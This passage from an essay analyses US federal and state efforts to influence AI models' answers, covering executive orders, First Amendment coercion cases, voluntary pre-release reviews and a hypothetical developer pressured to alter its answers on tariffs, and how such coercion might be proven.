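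The federal government has tried to stop states from changing models' answers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The order's targets included laws that would force a model to alter "truthful outputs", and it told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws. It named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed might push developers to produce false results.

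This theory could give the federal government power over the whole market. If the commission treated an altered answer as deceptive, it would have to decide which answer was true, even for models the government had never bought. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and an agency's policy statement does not bind the courts. By June 2026 the campaign against state AI laws had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over an attempt to withhold broadband money from states with disfavoured AI laws, and the attorneys general of 22 other states had objected separately.

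### Pressure without a law

Officials may criticise a company and ask it to change, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and gave the lists to the police. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court treated its notices as censorship because a distributor would not see them as mere advice.

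The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered an insurer leniency for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The Court held that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. But an appeals court ended the case against the regulator in 2025 because earlier law had not clearly enough established that her conduct was illegal.

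AI developers have good reason to take a government request seriously. In June 2026 Trump asked them to submit advanced models voluntarily for federal review up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The same month, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The government lifted the controls within weeks but reserved the right to reconsider. The Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* cites a report that officials initially gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take one model offline. The article warns that the government could use such a "kill switch" against models that contradict or embarrass it.

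There is no sign that models' answers to political questions motivated these actions. The danger is that the same officials could bring up such answers later, when a developer knows how quickly they can stop a release. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the White House had sent developers draft standards for the voluntary reviews by late July but had not published them. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the danger somewhat, because its emergency orders would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still call a developer and apply pressure informally.

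Of all these methods, private pressure during a voluntary review could come closest to a viewpoint licence. Quillmoor might submit its model for a security test, be told by officials that its answers on tariffs are "unhelpful", and change them to avoid a delay. A court would have no order to review, and Quillmoor might prefer a quick release to a lawsuit. An attorney general's investigation could have a similar effect, but it would usually produce a written demand that the company could challenge.

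Users would have trouble suing in Quillmoor's place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people sued because they believed pressure from the Biden administration had led platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not link particular removals to particular government contacts, and the platforms had often moderated similar posts before officials got involved. Users with better evidence can succeed. FIRE's brief cites an injunction that a judge granted in April 2026 to people who track sightings of immigration officers. The judge found that federal officials had probably coerced technology companies into removing the trackers' work.

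For a chatbot, the best evidence would be a message in which an official asked for a different political answer and mentioned a pending release, investigation or export decision. Without such a message, researchers would need recordings of the model's answers from before and after officials contacted the company. A sudden change only on tariffs, in Quillmoor's model but not in those of companies that officials had not contacted, would suggest pressure. Quillmoor might still have changed the answers to suit its customers, so its internal records would matter too.

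How officials treated companies that refused would be just as revealing. If Quillmoor refused to change its model's answers on tariffs and then waited three months for a security review that its rivals completed in a week, officials would have to explain the delay.
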